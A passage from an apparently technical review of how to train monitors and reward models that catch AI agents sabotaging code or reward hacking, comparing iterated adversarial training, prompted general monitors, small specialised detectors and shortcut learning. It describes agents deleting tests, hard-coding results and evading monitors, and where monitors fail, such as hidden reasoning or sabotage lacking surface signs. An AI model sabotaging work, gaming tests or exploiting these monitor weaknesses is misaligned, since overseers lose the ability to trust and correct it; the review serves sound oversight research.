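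Kim and Lee's verifier trains on translations from all rounds so far, with round i weighted in proportion to 2ⁱ. After round 2, the shares of rounds 0, 1 and 2 are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The newest round's share stays slightly above half as more rounds are added. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing proofs in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become more robust. The weighting is a sensible compromise for a team that wants to emphasise its current agent without discarding older examples, but Kim and Lee ran only two rounds of translator training and did not compare it with equal shares or with the newest round alone.

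### Twenty rounds with human adversaries

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested a much longer series of rounds, with people as the adversaries. The model's task was natural language inference, or judging whether a sentence follows from a passage. Wallace and colleagues updated their model after every round, whereas Bartolo and colleagues had collected questions against three fixed models.

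The researchers used ten passages and collected sentences in three ways. In the ordinary condition, workers wrote sentences without seeing a model. In the static condition, they saw a model's predictions and earned a bonus for each sentence that fooled it, but the model never changed. In the dynamic condition, the bonus was the same, but the researchers retrained the model after each round on everything collected so far. Each condition ran for 20 rounds and produced 11,000 sentences. Other workers then checked the labels, and the researchers removed sentences on which these workers disagreed. This left 7,684 ordinary sentences, 7,102 static ones and 6,911 dynamic ones.

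To compare the data, they trained new copies of the same starting model on each collection and tested them on about 1,000 sentences that researchers had written about the same passages without trying to fool any model. The copy trained on all the dynamic data was 84.4% accurate. It made 26% fewer errors than the copy trained on ordinary data, which puts the ordinary copy's accuracy at about 79%. The copy trained on static data came between the two, and both gaps were statistically significant. People were 93.2% accurate. The dynamic data produced the most accurate copy even though it was the smallest of the three sets.

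The static condition separates the benefit of having an adversary from the benefit of updating the adversary's target. The updates helped, but less so when the researchers trained a different, newer model on the same data. That model scored 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with static data and 85.8% with dynamic data, so slightly more than half of the gain from dynamic data over ordinary data came from having an adversary at all.

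Ordinary data gave better results for the first four rounds, or about 2,200 sentences per condition before checking. Wallace and colleagues suggest that a small set of varied, difficult examples is hard to learn from, while a large one eventually covers more of the task. A company that can afford only one or two small rounds may therefore do better with ordinary examples.

The dynamic sentences also became more complex as the model improved, while the other two sets stayed about the same. In samples of equal size, the dynamic set had the largest vocabulary and its sentences resembled one another least. But it was little better than the static set at avoiding surface signs of the label. A model that saw the sentences without the passages could guess about 70% of the labels in both adversarial sets, compared with 75% in the ordinary set. Among sentences made almost entirely of words from the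 passage, 47% followed from it in the dynamic set, 49% in the static set and 54% in the ordinary set.

The gains were also limited to the ten passages. After twenty rounds, all three copies did about as well on two standard tests with other material as the starting model, which had seen none of the new data. A monitor retrained repeatedly on sabotage in one codebase could likewise improve only on that codebase.

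### Keeping or discarding the old rounds

Wallace and colleagues kept every round's data, so their experiment doesn't show whether the older data helped. Dropping it could help, because the newest examples best match what the overseer is about to judge and older ones use up part of a limited training run. But if an agent moves from deleting tests to hard-coding the expected results, a monitor trained only on hard-coded results might miss a later agent that goes back to deleting tests, and the cycle could repeat.

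Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared both options directly in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way to train a policy with a reward model. They used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead of people to rank answers, so they could check each policy against the standard that the smaller reward models were trained to learn. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the smaller reward models had 70 million.

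In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts and the gold model ranked them. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new reward model and used it to train a new policy from the original starting point. They tried three ways of choosing the reward model's data:

- Use only the 1,000 newest pairs.
- Draw equal samples from all rounds, keeping the total at 1,000. In the fourth round, this means about 250 pairs from each.
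- Use all the pairs, which makes 4,000 in the fourth round.

All three choices of data reduced overoptimisation. The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far each policy had moved from its starting point. It is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as the policy's answers become less typical of the original. The gold scores of first-round policies became negative beyond a divergence of about 200, but by the fourth round they stayed positive with every choice of data.

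Using all the pairs gave the best gold scores, especially at divergences between 50 and 200, but it used four times as much data. Comparing the two sets of 1,000 pairs is the fair test of whether older grades help, and there the sample from all rounds "slightly outperformed" the newest pairs. Wolf and colleagues plot this difference without giving a figure. They ran the newest-only version with four random seeds and the others with eight, so the small gap could be due to chance. The newest-only version did consistently well in the final round on a measure of how closely the distribution of the reward model's scores matched that of the gold model's.

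The set-up may also favour older data. Each policy restarts from the original model, so early in training it writes answers like those from the first round. A reward model trained only on the newest pairs has to score these answers without having seen any like them. A company that deploys only its latest agent wouldn't have this problem, although some of the agent's sabotage could still be crude.

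The experiment gives no reason to discard old examples. The company has already paid for them, and keeping them only lengthens training. The equal-size comparison matters more for deciding which new examples to buy, but it doesn't establish that buying more from an old, weak agent would be better than buying more from the current one.

Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the old reward models instead of the old data. They averaged the models' scores, averaged their weights, or took the lowest score any model gave each answer. With small reward models, averaging worked about as well as using the newest model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest worked nearly as well as training on all the data by the fourth round. Taking the lowest score would suit a monitor that must keep catching old tricks, but the company would have to run every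 old monitor on every transcript.

### Accuracy on and off the current policy

Examples produced by the policy that an overseer will judge are called on-policy data. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, varied their share while keeping the prompts the same. For some prompts, the reward model trained on a pair of answers from the policy, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. For the others, it trained on a pair from UltraFeedback, a public collection of ranked answers. A separate reward model supplied all the rankings. They then measured how often each trained reward model ranked a pair correctly:

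| Share of training pairs from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

Training only on the policy's own answers gave the best accuracy on those answers, but replacing a quarter of them with UltraFeedback answers lowered that accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points and raised accuracy on UltraFeedback answers by 10.2 points. Leaving out the policy's answers altogether lowered accuracy on them by 7.3 points. These results favour a mixture with a large share from the newest policy, which is close to what Kim and Lee chose. They are only indirect evidence about data from old rounds, because the UltraFeedback answers do not come from earlier versions of the same policy.

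For a reward model, accuracy is only part of the reason to use current data. Razin and colleagues also consider the variance of the scores it gives to a policy's answers to the same prompt. If nearly all the answers get the same score, the policy has little to learn from, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

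V^(−1/3),

where V is the average variance over the training prompts at the start. If V falls to an eighth, this minimum time doubles. In their experiment, the variance was 0.630 for the reward model trained only on the policy's answers and 0.314 for the one trained on none of them. A perfectly accurate reward model with an artificially low variance of 0.111 improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones did.

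The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that works well for training one policy may work badly for the next. In experiments that trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model depended on the language model. This is another reason to retrain reward models, though it doesn't apply to a monitor that only flags transcripts.

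### One round behind

An overseer trained on the current policy judges the next one. Wolf's experiment shows the effect of this delay. In every round, the mismatch between the learned and gold scores grew again as the policy moved far from its starting point. The improvements became small after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

A new overseer may also fail to repair a policy that has already overoptimised. When each round started from the previous policy instead of the original model, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth, even though the reward models had trained on newer data. Starting from a blend of the previous policy and that policy's own starting point worked better, but it didn't fix the worst runs. Returning to the original model each time was the safest choice, but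 it discarded what the policy had learned in between.

Shorter rounds would reduce the delay, but they can also make results worse. Ackermann and colleagues, who updated their reward model without new labels, got better results updating it every 100,000 training samples than every 25,000 or 50,000. They suspect this is because another part of the training system, which predicts future rewards, has to start again after each update and is unreliable at first.

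A company can avoid part of the delay by testing each new agent before deploying it. It can ask the agent to sabotage practice tasks, retrain the monitor on the results and then deploy both. The monitor will have been trained on what the agent does when asked, though perhaps not on what it would do unprompted. This won't help with an agent that keeps learning after deployment, or with a reward model, because the policy being trained changes in response to the reward model's scores.

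### The price of new labels

Each round also needs new labels. Wallace and colleagues estimate that a dynamic example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, because workers took longer to write and check it. They still consider the dynamic data better value in the long run, since accuracy with ordinary data soon levelled off. But workers fooled the model less often as it improved, so each successful attack cost more. Similarly, a company with a good monitor may have to pay for many attempts before it finds one the monitor misses.

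Ackermann and colleagues try to avoid the cost by reusing old labels. They give more weight to pairs that the new policy would be likely to write. For a pair of answers a and b to a prompt x, the weight is

w = π₂(a | x) · π₂(b | x) / [π₁(a | x) · π₁(b | x)],

where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities of an answer under the old and new policies. If the new policy is three times as likely to write one answer and twice as likely to write the other, the pair counts six times. On average, the weighted old data then have the same loss as fresh data from the new policy.

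On a summarisation task, this method raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, with a larger reward model as the judge. Only part of this gain came from the reweighting. The usual training method penalises a policy for moving away from the original model, whereas this one penalises it for moving away from the previous policy. In a separate test with a single training run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The raw weights also vary so much that the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.01.

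A more basic limit is that reweighting can only change the emphasis on old examples, so it can't show the monitor new kinds of sabotage. If the old agent never tampered with a log file in any of the company's transcripts, no choice of weights will teach the monitor what that looks like.

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, get the reward model's labels from the training process itself. After each policy update, they assume that the policy's new answer to a prompt is better than its old one, and they train the reward model on that pair. They leave out pairs where the current reward model scores the old answer much higher. This raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate on a test of chat ability from 23.1% to 54.1%, compared with 47.2% after three rounds of a standard iterative method.

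That assumption is reasonable while training improves the answers, but an overseer's job is to detect when it doesn't. If the policy has learned to mislead the reward model, its newer answers are worse and the automatic labels reward the deception. The filter offers little protection because it relies on the same reward model.

The other experiments on retraining had an independent source of correct labels. Kirchner's problems had known answers, several workers checked Wallace's sentences, and Wolf had the gold model. A company that retrains on its agents' ordinary work may have no such source. Suppose an agent sabotages 100 transcripts and the monitor catches 60. If the company treats everything the monitor passed as honest, the other 40 enter the next training set with the wrong label, and the new monitor learns to pass them too. The company avoids this problem when it orders the sabotage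 itself, because it then knows the correct labels.

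## The case for general-purpose monitors without adversary examples

The company could also do without sabotage examples. It could prompt a capable language model with an explanation of what counts as sabotage and have it give each transcript a suspicion score. If the scores weren't good enough, the company could train the model on related tasks that have plenty of data, such as spotting users who want help with a cyberattack. Nobody wrote the harmful requests in that data to get past a sabotage monitor, so the company wouldn't have to decide how skilled an adversary should be.

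The main attraction is that a monitor that never trains on invented sabotage can't learn its quirks, which can be strong. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) used transcripts of agents whose prompts had told them to cheat. On the original transcripts, which included those prompts, a classifier that only counted words in the first two actions reached an AUROC of about 0.97. A second version left out the prompts and reworded the agents' messages, but an automated check still found apparent references to the instruction in 34% of the transcripts, which Belenky and colleagues discarded. If a team missed such references, its monitor would work only on agents that mention being told to cheat.

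Developers can also change a prompt quickly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, reads a written policy and judges content against it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, this works especially well when a harm is new or changing, or when developers have too few samples to train a good classifier. Sabotage by AI agents meets both conditions. But classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still do better, according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*.

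### Training on neighbouring tasks

Martin and Roger provide the main evidence that training on other tasks can substitute for training on sabotage. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters to answer a yes-or-no question about a text with a single token. They used three training sets, which were 50,000 conversations, some with users who wanted help with a cyberattack; 50,000 conversations about chemistry, some of them about chemical weapons; and 25,000 film reviews to sort into positive and negative. The target task was to spot agents that did something dangerous and unrequested while working on a coding task. The data for this task were 4,000 transcripts from four environments, two for training and two for testing.

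Training on the cyberattack conversations brought 75% of the gain from training on agent transcripts. For example, if the transcripts raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.92, the conversations would raise it to 0.89. They were the closest of the three sets to the target task and transferred best. But training on the film reviews worked surprisingly well on another test, in which the monitor had to judge whether a model answering a biology question was secretly working on a mathematics problem. Martin and Roger attribute this partly to the untrained model's very poor calibration on that test. Some of the benefit may therefore come from practice at giving yes-or-no scores and have little to do with misbehaviour.

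Neighbouring data also helped when some agent transcripts were available. Performance was still improving when cyberattack conversations outnumbered agent transcripts 14 to 1, even though that imbalance might have turned the model into little more than a cyberattack classifier. The company could therefore combine the two approaches by supplementing a small set of sabotage examples with a lot of misuse data.

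Training only on one-token answers also made the models better at judging transcripts after reasoning. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on cyberattack conversations raised its AUROC with reasoning from 0.84 to 0.94. Over eight attempts at the same transcript, an untrained model detected an agent's hidden task only some of the time, while a trained one detected it in nearly every attempt and was more likely to give the transcript a high score. One-token training on agent transcripts worked about as well as reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts after reasoning, and doing both worked best. However, Martin and Roger did little to tune the reinforcement learning, and a first trial on a model outside the Qwen3 family brought only small, inconsistent gains with reasoning.

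They also tried training the model on its own labels. The model reasoned about each transcript, labelled it, trained to give that label as a one-token answer, and repeated the process. After five rounds it performed almost as well as a model trained on the correct labels. This could save the company a lot of labelling, but the transcripts still have to include some misbehaviour, and the model would again train on any faults it missed as if they were honest work.

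### When training overrides the prompt

Fine-tuning can undo the main advantage of a prompted monitor, because the model may infer its task from the training examples and stop following the prompt. Martin and Roger found that a model trained to flag cyberattacks also flagged chemical harms and misinformation, even when it was prompted to look only for cyberattacks. They call this overflowing. They also gave a trained model conversations similar to its training data and asked whether the user was French. It kept answering yes for the harmful ones, a mistake it hadn't made before training. They call this sticking. It occurred when the new texts closely resembled the training data, so it didn't affect monitors trained on cyberattack conversations and then used on agent transcripts. But it could affect a company that trains a monitor on its own agents' transcripts and later wants to look for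 something else in them.

Further training on ordinary instructions and answers largely corrected both failures and made the models only slightly worse at the original task. The order mattered because training minimises the average loss per token, and a classification example contributes just one token to the loss. Martin and Roger had 3,000 such examples and 200,000 instructions, whose answers averaged 4,000 tokens, or 800 million in total. In a shuffled mixture, only about one token in 267,000 was a classification answer, so those answers had little influence.

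When the classification examples came first, they made up the whole loss during that stage, and the model retained most of what it had learned through the second stage. At all three sizes, the result was comparable to classification training alone. The second stage may have done little damage because the model had written the answers in the instruction data, so it didn't have to learn a new style. Shuffling can also work if the classification loss gets a much larger weight. Multiplying it by 125 worked on the smallest model.

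### How well prompted models detect cheating

Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, measured how well language models detect reward hacking, or satisfying a test or score without doing the intended task, when they have no special training for it. They gave six models the same prompt and 5,021 responses from six public datasets, and counted a suspicion score of 50 out of 100 as the threshold for flagging. Two of the datasets consist of long transcripts of agents using tools. Five of the models judged all six datasets:

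| Model | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Accuracy on agent transcripts | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The two best monitors did well for cheap models with no training for the task. The weakest flagged more than a third of the honest responses. Its scores were generally high, so a threshold of 50 was too low for it. Even Gemini's false positive rate of 2.2% would be too high for a company with many thousands of honest transcripts a day.

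The four better models were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the agent transcripts, which matter most to the company, than on the other datasets. This was mainly because they missed more cheating, with catch rates 25 to 28 points lower. The two groups of datasets also differ in length, subject, type of cheating and labelling, so it isn't clear what makes the agent transcripts harder. A stronger model would probably do better.

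Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on five of the six datasets and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each one in turn. The average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, and the model improved on five of the six. On the other, a set of short language and coding tasks, AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.729. The model also became much more confident in some of its mistakes, which makes it harder to choose a threshold.

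Training on one format made the model worse on the other. After training on free-form responses, its AUROC on multiple-choice questions fell from 0.587 to 0.445, and after training on multiple-choice questions, its AUROC on free-form responses fell from 0.783 to 0.492, about chance. A company that fine-tunes a monitor on related tasks should therefore check it on real agent transcripts, because Martin and Roger's 75% may not hold for other data.

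Prompted models are sensitive to format too. When Quan and colleagues removed the reasoning from the responses, the AUROC of the small Qwen model without fine-tuning rose from 0.779 to 0.849, but Qwen Flash's AUROC, measured on a smaller set, fell from 0.977 to 0.950.

More elaborate procedures can help a prompted monitor, but they don't reliably make a weak one effective. *No One Monitor Fits All*, presented in 2026, compares five procedures, including questioning the agent and having models debate its conduct, on five models. GPT-5 needed only to read the transcript. GPT-4o's AUROC rose by 0.31 when it judged a debate without seeing the transcript, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini gained less from every procedure. The paper concludes that these procedures help stronger monitors more than weak ones, although the strongest had little need of them.

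*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that developers often run cheap monitors on most of their traffic and keep stronger ones for riskier activity. If the cheap monitor is also used to flag risky activity, any sabotage it misses may never reach the stronger one. Specialised training is therefore most likely to be worth its cost for the cheap monitor.

### A small detector with specialised training

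Belenky and colleagues show that such a monitor can take little compute to train. Their detector has 14 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a modern language model, and took 15 hours to train on a laptop. They trained it on 5,689 transcripts of agents working on command-line tasks, including some agents that cheated. On 442 test transcripts, the detector had an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.951 for GPT-5.4 with a monitoring prompt. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector caught 91% of the cheating and GPT-5.4 caught 71%.

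The detector's scores were lower, at 0.947 and 83%, on the full test set of 690 transcripts. This set included agents that had been told to cheat but hadn't, which made honest and dishonest work harder to tell apart. GPT-5.4's reported AUROC is also higher, at 0.972, on the benchmark creators' own larger set. The two monitors therefore rank transcripts about equally well, but by a rough estimate the detector costs between a thousand and a hundred thousand times less per transcript.

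The same three agent models produced the transcripts for training and testing, so the detector's performance on a new agent is unknown. The detector also depends heavily on agents' written reasoning. Its AUROC fell to 0.621 without that reasoning, and a version trained without it reached only 0.763. In the benchmark's own tests, prompted judges reached 0.917 without the reasoning. A general-purpose monitor may be the safer choice when agents' reasoning is hidden or unreliable, even if a specialised one does better on transcripts like those it was trained on.

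### The reply from misuse classifiers

Those who prefer to train on adversaries can point to Anthropic's misuse classifiers, which screen conversations with its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes how researchers made the training data from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. A language model wrote requests and answers on both kinds of subject, and the researchers added variations, including translations, paraphrases and known types of jailbreak. For an early version, they also had a model invent new attacks. They left these attacks out of a later version because the supposedly harmless examples that came with them were too close to forbidden subjects.

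The later version used a fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku. It blocked more jailbreaks than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less to run, whether Sonnet's prompt only described the task, asked it to reason first or included 32 examples. With the fine-tuned Haiku in place, the system stopped more than 95% of test jailbreaks, compared with 14% without classifiers, and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations.

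Outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the early version, and the original paper reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that works on most forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later mentioned one from a bug bounty. The early version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, from 2026, uses the same method to make training data but changes what the classifiers read and how they work together. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious weakness, or 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the older design. The new system refused 0.05% of production requests. The paper's other comparisons use about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose attempts were never in the training data. These exchanges are a good test of how the classifiers handle new adversaries,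 though not necessarily more skilled ones.

These results are strong evidence for specialised training but weaker evidence for adversary examples, because the training data also included many plain requests, both harmful and harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* comes closest to testing adversary examples separately, in an experiment that changed how many kinds of variation the training data included. More kinds generally meant a higher catch rate at the same false-alarm rate, which supports training on a wide range of attacks, whatever their quality. The method may also work less well for monitoring agents, because a team can list forbidden chemistry far more completely than ways to sabotage a codebase.

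The same paper also reports that classifiers built on a model fresh from pretraining did better than those built on the same model after it had been trained to be a helpful and harmless assistant. The researchers think the assistant training had taught the model a notion of harm that conflicted with their narrower definition. A company that relies on a prompted assistant to find sabotage could run into the same conflict.

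### Adversary quality

None of these studies varied the skill of the adversary in training. Martin and Roger told the model that wrote their cyberattack conversations to stick to clear-cut cases, so their results don't show whether subtler ones would have transferred better. Quan and colleagues sort cheating by type and leave grades of severity for future work. We therefore don't know whether sabotage examples of any grade would much improve a capable model that already has a good prompt and training on related tasks.

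*Constitutional Classifiers* warns that low-quality attacks in the training data may make a classifier worse. It recommends keeping only attacks that get harmful answers from an unprotected model, though it doesn't test all of its advice in controlled experiments. This filter removes attacks that fail but would keep a crude attack that succeeds, so the advice is not a reason to leave out weak adversaries.

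## Whether weak examples teach the fault or its surface signs

Crude and expert sabotage can contain the same fault, such as code that skips a security check. Crude sabotage often also has surface signs that an expert would remove, such as a deleted test or a variable named "bypass". A monitor trained on crude sabotage might learn to recognise skipped checks, which would help it catch expert sabotage. Or it might learn to flag the surface signs and miss expert sabotage, despite excellent results on the examples its developers have. People who favour mixtures and curricula mostly expect the monitor to learn the fault, while those who favour training only on the strongest adversaries worry that it will learn the surface signs.

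Researchers call relying on surface signs shortcut learning. A model can lower its training loss by using any feature that separates bad examples from good ones, even if that feature isn't what makes them bad. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that many rules fit the training data when there are fewer examples than features. The training data can't show which of these rules would still work against an expert. Kirchner's verifiers probably learned such a shortcut when the helpful and sneaky provers drifted into different writing styles.

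### A monitor with two features

Suppose a monitor reads two numbers from each transcript, s, which measures a surface sign, and f, which measures the real fault. Both average 0 in honest transcripts. In sabotaged ones, f averages 1 whatever the saboteur's skill, while s averages 3 for weak saboteurs, 1.5 for middling ones and 0 for strong ones. Within each group, the two numbers are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Half of the training transcripts are honest.

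The monitor is a linear discriminant, which scores each transcript by a weighted sum of the two features. Each weight is the gap between the averages of the bad and good training examples, divided by the variance within those two classes:

w_s = d_s / v_s and w_f = d_f / v_f.

If an adversary's bad outputs average δ_s and δ_f, the monitor's AUROC against that adversary is

AUROC = Φ[ (w_s δ_s + w_f δ_f) / √(2(w_s² + w_f²)) ],

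where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The numerator is the average gap between the scores of a bad transcript and an honest one, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that gap.

Training on weak examples alone gives weights of 3 and 1. Against a strong adversary, the average gap is 1 and its standard deviation is √20, or 4.47, so the AUROC is Φ(0.22) = 0.59. Training on strong examples alone gives weights of 0 and 1, and the AUROC is Φ(1/√2) = 0.76.

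In an equal mixture of the three grades, the average of s among the bad examples is 1.5. The spread of the grades around that average adds 1.5 to the variance of the bad class, making it 2.5. The honest class has a variance of 1, so the average variance of the two classes is 1.75. The weight on s is therefore 1.5 / 1.75 = 0.86, the weight on f is still 1, and the AUROC against a strong adversary is Φ(0.54) = 0.70.

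| Training examples | Weights on s and f | Weak adversary | Middle adversary | Strong adversary | Adversary with reversed sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak only | 3 and 1 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Equal mixture | 0.86 and 1 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Strong only | 0 and 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The last column describes a future adversary for which s averages −1, such as an agent whose sabotaged code is tidier than its honest code. The monitor trained on weak examples then does worse than chance because it treats tidiness as a sign of honesty.

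Strongest-only training looks best in the last two columns, but the resulting monitor catches much less weak sabotage than one trained on the mixture. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor trained on strong examples catches 9% of strong sabotage and 9% of weak sabotage, while the monitor trained on the mixture catches 6% of strong sabotage and 65% of weak sabotage. A company that expects any crude sabotage might well prefer the mixture.

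Pooling the grades reduces the weight on the surface sign s but doesn't remove it. The weight depends on the average gap in s across all the bad examples, which stays above zero as long as some grades show the sign and none reverse it. The reduction can still be enough. With nine strong examples for every weak one, the weight falls to 0.21. The AUROC against strong adversaries is then 0.755, almost the same as for strongest-only training, and the AUROC against weak ones is 0.87 instead of 0.76.

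All these figures assume that strong examples are plentiful and correctly labelled. Suppose the monitor also uses 1,000 features unrelated to sabotage, and has to estimate every average from its training examples. With 100 strong examples and 100 honest ones, chance differences in the irrelevant features obscure the fault, and the AUROC against strong adversaries drops to about 0.56. A monitor trained on 10,000 weak examples and 10,000 honest ones gets about 0.59 against the same adversaries. Strongest-only training would need about 220 strong examples to match that, and about 20,000 to reach 0.75. A team that can get only a hundred strong examples may therefore do better with many weak ones, even if it only wants to catch strong adversaries.

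Wrong labels do the most harm when they follow a pattern. A team that randomly mislabels some harmless transcripts as expert sabotage will need more examples, but these errors don't change the direction of the monitor's weights. But if reviewers confirm expert sabotage only when it shows a surface sign, the "strong" examples will contain that sign and the monitor will still learn to rely on it.

The example also makes the fault equally visible at every grade. Real experts would probably hide both the fault and the surface sign, so every monitor in the table would do worse against them. But a language model can learn more flexible rules than a weighted sum. It could flag crude sabotage by its surface signs and still look for the fault when there are none, so training on a mixture may harm it less than it harms the monitors in the table.

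### Using the grade labels

Pooling throws away the information about which grade each example came from. Invariance methods use that information to look for features whose relationship with the label stays the same across groups. In the example, the gap in s halves between the weak and middle grades while the gap in f stays at 1, so such a method would drop s. Without any strong examples, it would produce a monitor with an AUROC of 0.76 against strong adversaries, compared with 0.64 from pooling the weak and middle grades.

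Worst-group training applies the worst-case objective to groups:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ).

If we use AUROC in place of the loss, worst-group training gives the same result as strongest-only training when all three grades are available, because the strong grade is the hardest. With only the weak and middle grades, it chooses the best rule for the middle grade. That rule still relies on s and gets an AUROC of 0.65 against strong adversaries. Worst-group training therefore protects a monitor if the proportions of known grades change, but offers little protection against a new grade.

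Both approaches have disappointed in practice. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), found that worst-group training could fail with large networks. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss on any group, so training on the worst group barely changes it. The method helped once they constrained the network strongly or stopped training early. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), compared invariance and other methods on image benchmarks and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as any. Adversaries add another difficulty, because if experts hide the fault too, its gap also shrinks from grade to grade, and an invariance method may discard the fault along with the surface signs.

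A team can also change the good examples, provided it knows which surface signs to add. If it adds suspicious variable names and deleted tests to harmless work, these features no longer separate bad from good. In the two-feature example, a monitor trained only on weak sabotage and honest transcripts altered this way gets weights of 0 and 1, the same as if it had trained on strong sabotage. This fits the finding by Gupta and colleagues that harmless look-alikes mattered more than the difficulty of the jailbreaks.

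### Reward models on unfamiliar answers

The evidence on how often real overseers learn the wrong feature is mixed. "Beat the AI" gives some reason for optimism, because training on questions that beat a weak reading model helped almost as much on the hardest test as training on questions that beat a strong one. Tests of reward models are less encouraging.

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-30B to choose which of two answers better followed an instruction, then tested it on different kinds of data. They built 69 pairs of training and test sets, some of which went from low-quality answers to high-quality ones. In one of these, each training example compared a program with one bug to a program with at least four, and the test used better code.

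Clymer and colleagues found that a model trained on Python problems chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time, and one trained on easy visual puzzles was right on 75% of much harder ones. But they also wrote tests that separated following instructions from features that usually go with it. In one, the instruction mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying it, and the reward models often scored the disobedient answer higher.

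The models tended to favour answers with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model can easily predict. They chose the lower-perplexity answer on 70% of test pairs, but the correct answer on only 66%. A sabotage monitor with this bias could catch crude sabotage, which often looks odd, but miss expert sabotage that reads like ordinary work.

Yet the models probably hadn't learned perplexity as a shortcut from their training pairs, because their reliance on it had a correlation of only 0.2 with how well it worked in training. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the models favour whatever features are common in pretraining text, though they consider their evidence weak. If they are right, a team can't remove the bias just by checking its own examples for surface signs.

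The 15 hardest cases form a benchmark. One of them reverses a surface sign by making the better answers always shorter in training and longer in the test. The best of seven methods, which worked with the model's internal representations, was close to chance or worse on six of the 15. Standard fine-tuning was more accurate than this method on familiar data (94% against 86%) but generalised less well. Larger models did no better on the tests designed to expose misleading features, though the largest was LLaMA-30B, now several generations old.

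Newer reward models also lose accuracy on unfamiliar data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 8 billion parameters on labels from smaller models, then tested the trained models on other datasets meant to measure the same quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. On the dataset used in training, accuracy was 1.01 percentage points below the ceiling set by correct labels. On the other datasets, it was 6.37 points below.

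Only 1.15 points of the 6.37-point gap came from the weak labels. The rest remained when the models trained on correct labels. A penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model's internal representations reduced the gap to 5.45 points. The datasets differ in prompts, writing style and annotators' preferences, and Le and colleagues do not separate the effects of these differences. Some of the gap may reflect real disagreement about what makes an answer helpful, which no choice of training examples could remove.

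Accuracy on familiar data is also little help in choosing an overseer. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared ordinary reward models with the scores implied by policies trained with DPO. The ordinary reward models were more accurate in 52% of comparisons on familiar data and in more than 90% on unfamiliar data.

### From one kind of cheating to another

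A detector that has learned what cheating is should recognise kinds of cheating it has never seen. Beigi, Jin and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), using small detectors that read a reward model's internal representations. They trained the detectors on three kinds of reward hacking: sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy), padding answers, and gaming the tests of a programming task.

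Detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.82 when they were trained and tested on the same kind of cheating. Those trained on sycophancy and tested on padding, or the reverse, scored 0.75 to 0.77. Detection transferred poorly to and from code gaming, with scores of only 0.55 to 0.62, not far above chance. When detectors were used to correct the rewards in training, one trained on sycophancy lowered the rate of code gaming from 61% to 48%, while one trained on code gaming lowered it to about 20%.

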